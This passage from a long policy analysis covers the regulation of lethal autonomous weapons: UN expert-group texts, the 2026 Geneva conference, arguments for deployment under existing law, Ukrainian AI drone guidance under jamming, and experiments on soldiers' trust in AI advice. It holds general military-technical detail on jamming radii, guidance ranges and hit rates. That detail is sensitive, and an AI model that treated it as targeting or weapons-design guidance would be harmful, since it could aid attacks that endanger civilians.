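The limits can also fail. A munition can stay within a boundary only if it can determine its position, and armies routinely jam satellite navigation. Designers would need to make it abort when it loses its position, but the enemy could then easily defeat it by jamming. Even at a risk of 0.6 per cent per launch, 1,000 launches would produce about six attacks on civilian vehicles. This calculation also assumes that errors occur at random. If the software always mistakes one model of harvester for a self-propelled gun, every launch repeats the mistake. Tight limits reduce the number of people exposed to such a fault, but an army still has to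 look for it.

### The United Nations text

The UN expert group on these weapons, known as the GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 trying to turn such ideas into wording every state could accept. Its December 2025 draft has the two-tier structure. It prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, any use whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and attacks on civilians. These prohibitions all restate existing law, and the draft does not ban weapons that target people.

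The draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It lists ways to achieve this, including limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A human would assess the legal obligations. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, and someone would have to be able to deactivate it in time, or it would have to disarm or destroy itself. However, the list follows the words "States should", while the prohibitions and some of the accountability duties use firmer language. A state could therefore reject every limit in the munition example and still claim to comply with the firmer parts.

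The draft is stricter about accountability. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states "must ensure individual accountability" through a responsible chain of human command. They must also have effective internal procedures for investigating possible violations of the law. To help people meet this responsibility, states should provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. These requirements do not settle whether it would be fair to blame a particular commander, which is the question behind the responsibility-gap argument.

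Only two sentences address bias. States should take measures to prevent and mitigate both "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", and automation bias, in each case "as much as possible". There is no threshold, no required test and no duty to show anyone the results, so an army that had checked its training images once could claim to have complied. The provision on automation bias is also difficult to apply to fully autonomous weapons, because there is no operator to defer to the machine during the attack. It would have to cover mission planners, who may accept the software's picture of an area too readily.

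Human control was the most contested subject. A November 2024 draft would still have banned systems operating without context-appropriate human control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2025 the United States objected that "human control" was a new term and that existing law did not require it, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recorded. In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which other delegations considered too weak.

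The final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, refers to "control and human judgment". Because the order was reversed, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", so a reader could argue that software may do the controlling. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states to keep "human" attached to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control. Italy understood the report to mean that humans may exercise control directly or indirectly. Indirect control would include setting the area and time before launch.

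Turkey put a narrower reading on record before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. She added that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has. If other governments read the report this way, it does not change what they may lawfully deploy.

Several safeguards disappeared before the report was adopted. The restriction to targets that are military by nature had been removed by the time the ICRC commented in August. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations" in the testing provisions. The United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting the following week shows that France listed gaps in the adopted report, including legal reviews of modified systems, limits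 on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability. Panama said that some of the guidance on applying human control in practice and ethical considerations were missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

A commander's warranted trust in a munition depends on tests of a particular version of its software. If the manufacturer updates the software and no one reviews it again, or if the munition can alter its own search area, the earlier tests reveal little about the weapon the commander is launching. The United States agreed that the group needed more time to decide when a modification should lead to a new review.

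Supporters of a treaty still wanted to build on the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The decision on negotiations fell to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The convention restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers through separate protocols, and an agreement on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

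Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 members of the convention that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

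The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September it had asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings, subgroups on legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. It accepted that human control over these weapons matters but thought each state should decide what form that control takes.

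European governments held different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland co-sponsored the proposal, and Austria had argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. France was willing to negotiate but would also accept any mandate that could win consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty in its September statement.

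*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Løvold works for an organisation that favours a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. By Thursday evening the proposal's main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

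The mandate that states adopted gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument by consensus. The group is also to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, JURIST reported. States also left open whether it will ban any weapon that existing law permits, and whether armies may use autonomous weapons against people.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate commits Russia and the United States to work on an instrument, whereas the previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument. But most states had backed a proposal for a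 treaty at the start of the week, and either country can still prevent one under this convention.

### What the Global Commission recommended

Governments and companies can adopt limits without waiting for a treaty. The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023, advised them how to do this. Its members included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision of the US directive.

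GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) proposed that developers build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage. It set out three principles. Military AI must comply with international law. Its design and testing must follow a structured process, so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Institutions must give those operators the training and understanding they need.

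The last principle matters for accountability because blame normally requires knowledge and control. With a fully autonomous munition, the last critical human decision is usually the launch, so the person who approves it would need to know the error rate, the test conditions and what is in the search area.

In its five core recommendations, the commission asks states to adopt national policies, backed by rigorous testing, that identify the points in a system's life at which someone must intervene. It also calls for a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to help countries that lack the skills. Only one of the five recommendations is for a legally binding agreement, on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons more generally, the commission's approach depends on states wanting to behave responsibly. Its advice does cover all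 military AI, including the decision-support software that the Geneva text doesn't cover.

### Limits without binding force

Treaty supporters object that voluntary limits will be abandoned when they are most needed. A commander who is losing ground and has jammed radio links has a strong incentive to let a weapon search a larger area for longer. A defence ministry can also quickly rewrite its own policy, and other states have no legal grounds to complain.

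Defenders of voluntary norms can reply that a text that the major military powers support may do more good than a treaty those powers refuse to join. Manufacturers could design weapons to comply with the text, and military lawyers could cite it when they review new weapons. This argument would be more persuasive if the text were specific. A lawyer could hold a manufacturer to a maximum search area or a duty to review every software update, but not to a phrase like "as much as possible".

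The alternative is a treaty outside the convention, which is how states banned anti-personnel mines and later cluster munitions. In March 2026 the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, saw a risk that some countries would take this route if the talks failed, ThePrint reported. Løvold thinks that states serious about protecting people now have to take it. India, South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people within a year or two, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

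### Limits that bind only the scrupulous

Sceptics of regulation worry that binding limits would restrain only the armies that intend to obey them. If one side's munitions must stop after 30 minutes and ignore pickup trucks while the other side's can search for targets all day, the law-abiding army loses equipment and soldiers. Recent experience with mines supports this view. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the Ottawa treaty because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

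Cheating would also be harder to detect than with mines. An inspector can dig up a mine and identify it, but the limits on a loitering munition are software settings, and the same drone can run with or without them. The best evidence would be the weapon's records, which its owner controls. Turkey has stated that nothing in the UN report should require states to share source code or training data. An outright ban on weapons that target people would be somewhat easier to monitor, because finding profiles of human figures in a wreck's software would be evidence of a violation.

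Supporters of limits answer that the law of war does not generally depend on reciprocity. An army may not shoot prisoners just because the enemy does. They can also argue that an army that accepts the limits gives up less than it seems to, because it may still use a drone to attack a pickup truck, for example, if an operator has selected the target. This option depends on the radio link. Under heavy jamming, the operator may be unable to select anything, and the army must then control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, use artillery or let the target go.

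Some of the limits also protect the army that observes them. Its own tanks are also military by nature, so a munition that strays outside its area, or is still searching after the front line has moved, may attack them. Armies therefore have their own reasons to restrict area and time. They have much less reason to protect farmers on the other side of the front, so a treaty would have to rely on law and outside pressure to protect them.

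## The case for deployment under existing law

Some governments, officers and philosophers oppose both a ban on autonomous weapons and new limits on them. They argue that the law of war already covers these weapons, and that armies can apply it through the chain of command and the kind of testing they use for other weapons. In their view, extra preconditions lead to soldiers' deaths by delaying the approval of useful weapons.

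Russia and the United States are among these governments. Ukraine's position is less clear. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no Ukrainian law or policy that defines an autonomous weapon. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", which describes current practice but sets no legal limit.

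Supporters of deployment under existing law argue that machines can do better than soldiers, that modern combat often leaves no time or radio link for a human decision, and that society already accepts similar risks from self-driving cars.

### What existing law already requires

Hardly anyone disputes that international law applies to military AI. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, cite a UN General Assembly resolution, passed by 159 votes to two in December 2024, which affirms that the law applies at every stage of the technology's life cycle.

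Sari and Evans, of the University of Exeter, want governments to keep legal duties separate from ethical aims. The British defence ministry's main guidance on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The ministry's scientists helped write "AI Ethics Playing Cards", one of which describes a strike that kills too many civilians because the software had flawed data about their movements, and includes the question of whether the commander or the developers are responsible. Sari and Evans answer that, whatever the ethics, the commander almost certainly broke the legal duty to take precautions. They fear that a ministry preoccupied with ethics will buy systems it cannot lawfully use and be cautious where the law does not require it.

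The same card rests on the assumption that software should support human judgment, not replace it. Sari and Evans think this distinction has little legal importance. In their view, people may let a machine make even legal assessments, such as whether a vehicle is a military objective, if no rule forbids it and the result complies with the law. On this reading, full autonomy is not illegal in itself.

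This reading also requires a commander to have good reason to believe that the machine's output meets the legal standard. Sari and Evans write that attacking without that reassurance is "no better than flipping a coin" and may make the attack indiscriminate. Commanders must also deal with errors from unrepresentative training data, because those errors are foreseeable. Much of what campaigners want on trust and bias is therefore already a legal duty, at least in general terms.

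The law does not specify how certain a commander must be. Sari and Evans note that no one agrees whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Engineers have to put a number into the software, even though soldiers can manage without one. If a weapon attacks everything it scores at 0.72 or above, and its scores are accurate, up to 28 of every 100 strikes could hit the wrong thing. At 0.98, the maximum is two. Two armies could choose these different thresholds and both claim to follow existing law. Sari and Evans want Britain to settle its national position, which would help British developers but would also add to the patchwork of national approaches that Austria warned about in Geneva.

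### Soldiers as the standard

*The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) summarises the best-known comparison between machines and soldiers, made by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin expects autonomous systems to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, because they often have more information about their surroundings and do not act from fear, anger, revenge, misplaced loyalty or the wish to survive. They will still make mistakes, but an army that rejects them for that reason may end up relying on soldiers who make more mistakes.

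Human failures are easy to find. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Other killings are deliberate. Russian pilots of small attack drones see their targets on live video, yet the Institute for the Study of War reports that they strike plainly civilian targets so often that the practice has become known as a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

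The Russian case supports Arkin's argument less than it first appears to, because his argument is about soldiers who fail to follow lawful orders. Commanders who order or tolerate attacks on civilians can give a machine the same targets, without the risk that a soldier will refuse.

A proper comparison of soldiers and software would need an error rate for soldiers, and armies do not routinely publish one. Investigators may count wrongful deaths, but no one records how often soldiers correctly hold fire on a civilian, so the rate cannot be calculated. It would also differ greatly between a patrol in an ambush and a headquarters with a week to plan. An army could show soldiers and software the same footage on a test range, but this would leave out the fear and anger that are supposed to cause the soldiers' mistakes.

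The benefit of autonomy also depends on which human the machine replaces. The usual alternative to a fully autonomous drone is a pilot several kilometres from the target, who has much less reason than an infantryman to shoot in self-defence, so remote control already provides much of the benefit Arkin expected from robots. Autonomy would remove the pilot's tiredness and rage, but also the pilot's understanding of the scene. Pfaff imagines soldiers bursting into a room as children run towards them with knives. Soldiers who know that Sikhs wear a ceremonial dagger, and who can see that the children are playing, will not fire. Pfaff thought in 2020 that programming a robot to understand this might be impossible. The best AI models have improved greatly since then, but cheap attack drones do not carry them. CSIS describes a Ukrainian guidance module, including camera and computer, that costs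 $50 to $100.

If a reliable trial found that soldiers wrongly attacked civilians in ten of every 1,000 engagements and machines did so in six, rejecting the machines would mean accepting four more wrongful attacks per 1,000 engagements. It would be very hard to defend that choice to the victims on the grounds that no one could fairly be blamed for the machines' errors. This is the best reason to doubt that accountability should be an absolute precondition for deployment.

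Pfaff answers that people stop following rules when no one is held accountable for breaking them. If armies can blame machines, they have an incentive to use machines more and to blame them even when a person was at fault. Violations could then increase over time, even if error rates fall at first. Pfaff offers no data for this prediction, but armies do have such an incentive.

Pfaff does not think that autonomous weapons are inherently wrong. He objects to activists who would require operators to have full awareness of the target area and the means to abort an attack, because soldiers rarely have such awareness and cannot call back a bullet. He would allow systems in which no operator can intervene, but only where commanders can trust them to perform at least as well as human soldiers. That is also a precondition, and it is hard to show that a weapon meets it without a baseline for how well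 soldiers perform. The exceptions are places such as the open sea, where there are so few civilians that both weapons and soldiers would rarely hit one.

### Jamming and automatic guidance in Ukraine

The necessity argument begins with the vulnerability of the radio link between pilot and drone. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team whose pilots steered by video. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reported that 43 per cent of the team's flights hit the intended target and that enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent.

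Ukrainian companies responded to jamming with automatic final guidance. CSIS describes one widely used system, the VGI-9, in which the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then flies the final approach, even if the link fails. Russia's portable jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object, while guidance software can recognise targets from about a kilometre in combat. The pilot can therefore choose the target before the drone reaches the jamming.

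According to CSIS, this raised hit rates from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent, so attacks that had needed eight or nine drones needed only one or two. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, not from trials, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting high numbers. In 2024 a Ukrainian official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent, The Christian Science Monitor reported, but put most units' existing rate at 30 to 50 per cent and new pilots' at as little as 10 per cent. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on who is using the software.

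Jajcay's numbers allow a rough check of the 70 to 80 per cent success rate. Of the flights that enemy jamming did not bring down, 62 per cent hit their targets (43 ÷ 69). The team's overall rate would have been 62 per cent if the jammed flights had done equally well, and 74 per cent if they had all hit. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is therefore believable only if the software also prevents other failures, such as pilot error or losing the signal near the ground, which it may well do. Even at 70 to 80 per cent, the team's success rate would have less than doubled, whereas CSIS reports a three- to fourfold increase. Jajcay's success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent when the missions that the team had to decline are included, and the software might have let the team fly some of those.

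Pilots' accounts are mixed. One told Reuters in November 2025 that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. Another, in an undated interview with Euromaidan Press, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly.

Better evidence came in September 2026, when Ukraine's government tested drone modules from seven companies. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The pilots took their hands off the controls, and a company needed two hits in up to three attempts to pass, according to LB.ua (2026). Six of the seven passed. The Ukrainian outlet dev.ua called it the first large comparative test of such modules against standard criteria.

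With only three attempts, a drone that hits just half the time would have an even chance of passing. The published criteria also measured only hits. They included no civilian vehicles that the drone had to leave alone, so a system that attacked any vehicle could have passed. A high hit rate is militarily useful and may save the lives of Ukrainian soldiers, but it does not show that the system can tell soldiers from civilians.

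The technology is spreading quickly all the same. The ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year. Axe (2026) reported in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that small drones began to receive AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and larger fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since the spring, the larger drones have been hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres from the front.

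### Whether necessity requires full autonomy

Most of this evidence concerns semi-autonomous weapons, in which a pilot selects the target and the software only completes the attack. Neither a ban on fully autonomous weapons nor the ICRC's limits would prohibit them. Supporters of the necessity argument need cases in which the operator cannot choose a target, even beforehand.

Russia's larger jammers disrupt signals over far wider areas than portable ones, and hills can cut a drone off from its pilot. A fibre-optic cable makes jamming impossible, but Jajcay warns that it snags on obstacles, prevents the drone from circling and roughly doubles the price. Where signals are blocked and a cable is impractical, an army may have to choose between a drone that searches by itself and no drone at all. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, told CSIS that it was working on drones that could find and attack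 targets within a set zone without any communication.

The need for speed is clearest in air defence. Russia's jet-powered attack drones reach 500 to 600 kilometres per hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). At the higher speed they cover ten kilometres in a minute. Ukraine has responded with an interceptor that flies itself once an operator has clicked on the target, and it shot down a Russian drone in a combat trial in June 2026. A person still chose the target, but fifty drones arriving together would require fifty clicks, and at some point an operator could only watch and stop mistakes, as is already the case with warships' guns. The risk to civilians is also lower than on the ground, because few civilian objects resemble an attack drone at that speed, although debris still falls on people below.

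The necessity argument is weaker for a munition that searches for and attacks vehicles near a town, because a truck parked behind the front seldom has to be destroyed within seconds and may belong to a farmer. The argument is strong for air defence and for some attacks under heavy jamming, but it does not justify full autonomy wherever autonomy would be convenient. Military need also cannot excuse an unlawful attack, because the law of war already takes military need into account.

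### Maven and the value of speed

The US military's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and select targets. Kahn and colleagues, including the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, cite a 2024 study of its use by the army's 18th Airborne Corps. With Maven, 20 people performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. This helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

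These figures describe staffing and speed, not the share of targets correctly identified with or without Maven. Speed can improve accuracy by shortening the time between the last sighting and the strike, since a launcher seen beside a school at nine o'clock may have gone by noon. But speed can also reduce accuracy by leaving staff less time to check.

The number of wrongful strikes depends partly on what an army does with the time that faster targeting saves. Suppose 2 per cent of its targets are wrong. If it attacks 500 targets, it makes ten wrongful strikes. If it uses the time to attack 5,000, it makes 100. The error rate would have to fall to 0.2 per cent to keep the total at ten. The army could instead attack the same 500 and spend the extra hours checking them.

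Sari and Evans argue that when staff cannot tell how software reached a recommendation, they may have to reassess the intelligence by hand to meet their legal duties, which slows targeting "down to human speed again". The army can avoid this delay only if it has already established that the software is reliable for the task. Existing law can therefore remove much of the advantage of an AI system that no one has tested properly.

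Pfaff's example from Iraq shows why speed alone is not enough. Some American units used software to find the safest route for convoys, and it once recommended a road where soldiers then died in an attack. Convoys had stopped using that road because it was so dangerous, so there were no recent attacks on record and the software treated it as safe.

Maven is also a decision-support system, so its record provides little evidence about weapons that select targets themselves. If anything, it suggests that an army can operate far faster while a person still approves the strike, although the value of that approval depends on how carefully the person considers it.

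### When both sides have the machines

Russia is developing similar weapons. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes Russia's Tyuvik drone, whose autopilot reportedly relies on stored maps and image recognition. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software because, as CSIS reports, an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

Air defence has followed the same pattern. By late September 2026, Ukraine was shooting down 55 per cent of Russia's jet drones, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026). President Zelenskyy said Russian documents showed plans to spend heavily on jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027. Zoria's headline puts the planned spending at $12 billion.

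An advantage that lasts only months can still save many lives, and a government whose enemy has a weapon has an obvious reason to want it too. Slow approval can use up most of that advantage. If a new guidance system keeps its lead for eight months, the army loses three quarters of the benefit to a six-month review, but only about a sixteenth to a two-week review. The claim that preconditions lead to more deaths is therefore mainly an objection to preconditions that take a long time to meet.

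Once both sides have the weapons, much of the advantage disappears, but people living near the front face errors from both sides' machines. Both armies might then be better off with shared limits, if each could trust the other to observe them.

### Self-driving cars

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued that critics apply a double standard to autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. A self-driving car can also malfunction, be hacked or kill a bystander, and it can be just as unclear who is to blame. Scholars try to work out how a car's manufacturer and owner should share responsibility, but many of them call for a ban on the weapons. Dombrovszki concluded that people should accept or reject both technologies unless someone can identify a relevant difference, though he did not claim to have shown that armies should use autonomous weapons.

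Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that machines cannot act for the right reasons, an objection that also seems to count against driverless cars. They suggested two differences between cars and weapons: cars are meant to transport people safely, and they rarely face life-and-death decisions, whereas weapons face them all the time. Dombrovszki replied that killing enemy soldiers in a just war is permissible, so only accidental civilian deaths should count, and he thought cars and weapons differed only slightly in that respect. He gave no figures, and he assumed that autonomous weapons would operate only in militarised zones, where civilians would probably be safe. That assumption is risky if Ukrainian officials are right about the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

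People who share the road with self-driving cars may benefit from fewer crashes and can vote for the government that licenses the cars, but a farmer under an enemy's drones has neither advantage. Regulators can also compare the cars with human drivers, because police and insurers record crashes and there are good estimates of how far people drive, whereas no such baseline exists for soldiers.

The biggest difference is deception. Pedestrians and other drivers usually want a self-driving car to recognise them. Dombrovszki acknowledged in a footnote that camouflage and mimicry are common in battle, but thought everyone has an interest in keeping combatants and civilians clearly distinct. Many combatants have no such interest. A fighter in a civilian pickup truck is safer if the enemy's software classifies him as a farmer, which is one reason the law forbids soldiers to pose as civilians in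 order to attack.

CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage in Ukraine keep changing, so Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their software on new data from the front. They could also let it accept looser matches, but these would probably include more civilian vehicles. The enemy can respond to either change by altering its camouflage again. A weapon's tests may therefore be out of date after a month at the front, unlike a carmaker's tests on the same streets, where pedestrians don't try to fool the car.

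This objection is weaker against Dombrovszki's point about responsibility. If courts can divide the blame for a car crash between a manufacturer and an owner, they could in principle divide the blame for a drone strike among a manufacturer, a commander and a defence ministry. But crash investigators normally have the car, its records and witnesses who are free to talk. After a drone strike, the wreckage may lie in enemy territory, and the army that launched the drone usually holds whatever records remain.

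## Whether people rely on autonomous systems to the right degree

Supporters of deployment under existing law expect commanders to use a weapon only when they have good reason to rely on it, but people often misjudge how far they can rely on much simpler machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

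### What warranted trust requires

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) introduced a model that researchers still draw on. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, and trust makes them more inclined to use it, but circumstances also affect whether they do. A soldier who trusts a drone may have no time to launch it, while one who distrusts it may launch it anyway because nothing else can reach the target.

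A survey of how much soldiers trust autonomous weapons is a poor guide to how they will use them. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers.

Lee and See call warranted trust "calibrated trust". Trust that matches a machine's average performance can still be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose recognition software is right 99 per cent of the time over desert and 80 per cent of the time in villages. A crew that expects about 90 per cent everywhere trusts it too little over desert and too much in villages. Lee and See call this poor resolution. Trust should also be specific, because a crew might be right to trust a drone's navigation but wrong to trust its target recognition, or right to trust both until fog comes in.

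People can base their trust on a machine's record, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowing what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile.

What people trust the machine to do also matters. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, points out that a weapon could reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without checking for civilians nearby. A second weapon might hit fewer vehicles because it holds back when the expected harm to civilians is high. An army fighting tanks could be right to trust the first weapon, while a peacekeeping force could be right not to.

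### The West Point experiment

The most direct evidence about soldiers comes from Kahn and colleagues, who compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. The cadets took part in May 2025 through a compulsory course, for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. The comparison included only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

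Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy by checking three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft under time limits of ten or seven seconds. They gave a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the five harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice. The main analysis uses only the five easier rounds.

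The experiment had nine conditions. Eight of them combined three factors: whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or that both were still under way, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not revise their answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
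|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, a statistically significant difference. The adjusted estimates are higher mainly because they have a different denominator. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The advice was wrong in about half the trials, so the same 20 errors amount to nearly 8 per cent of the trials with wrong advice. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it changes the result only slightly.

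Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice, but the rates of algorithm aversion they report, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, are probably much too high. The counts suggest that these rates include everyone who received right advice and kept their first answer, even if that answer was already right. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, about 200 of the 229 supposed refusals came from cadets whose first answer was already right, leaving only about 30 real refusals. The civilian figure has the same problem, so the nearly identical rates do not show that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

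The experiment also cannot show whether participants relied on the adviser more when it performed better, because its performance never varied. It was right about half the time, whatever participants had read about its testing. That is no better than chance on a question with two possible answers, and anyone who knew this would have ignored the advice. Participants had no way of knowing, because they received feedback only during practice.

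Kahn and colleagues are most encouraged by the finding that cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed that the adviser was well tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while civilians changed theirs about equally often either way (11.7 against 11.4 per cent). An army would want its officers to respond to evidence of testing, but the description of the testing had no connection with accuracy, so the cadets were responding to an empty assurance. They also switched about as often on AI advice as on human advice (6.5 against 6.1 per cent), which suggests that their errors had more to do with taking advice than with machines.

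Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, although they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But knowledge of AI did not predict errors once the analysis controlled for whether a person was a cadet or a civilian. The results may also reflect how the academy selects its students, or cadets may have looked harder at the pictures than civilians answering a survey.

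Other limits make it risky to apply the results to war. Cadets are not yet officers, and nobody in the experiment was tired or afraid. The civilians took part three years earlier, before most people had used a modern chatbot. The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice, and left out errors of omission, such as overlooking an ambulance that the software failed to mark.

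### Other experiments on trust in military AI

As Kahn and colleagues describe the 2024 study of all nine countries, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence, and did not fall steadily as people learned more about AI. A short introductory course might therefore leave some soldiers worse at supervising AI than if they had taken no course.

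Paul Lushenko's 2025 experiment measured American officers' attitudes using a conjoint design, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary. Kahn and colleagues summarize this experiment and an earlier study of cadets as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how armies should use and oversee it. The findings are reassuring about what officers believe, but they do not show how officers would act if they had ten seconds to decide.

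Little other research is available. More than half of the papers on autonomous weapons that Cools and Maathuis reviewed were position papers. Only three were surveys, and one of those was about software for fighting malware.

### What the USS Vincennes's system displayed

Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner as an example of algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicts them. In endorsing it, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which people had to judge for themselves.

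Aegis recorded the aircraft's position, speed, height and transponder code. The ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and sending a code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can also send Mode III codes, so the code did not establish what the aircraft was.

The crew came to believe the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter because of a reading on a separate instrument. An operator used the instrument to query the aircraft's transponder as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The instrument did not follow the aircraft automatically, and the operator left it aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. It then showed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an officer had a sailor check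 the flight schedule, but the sailor reported no such flight. The room was dark, the flight was late and the schedule involved a change of time zone.

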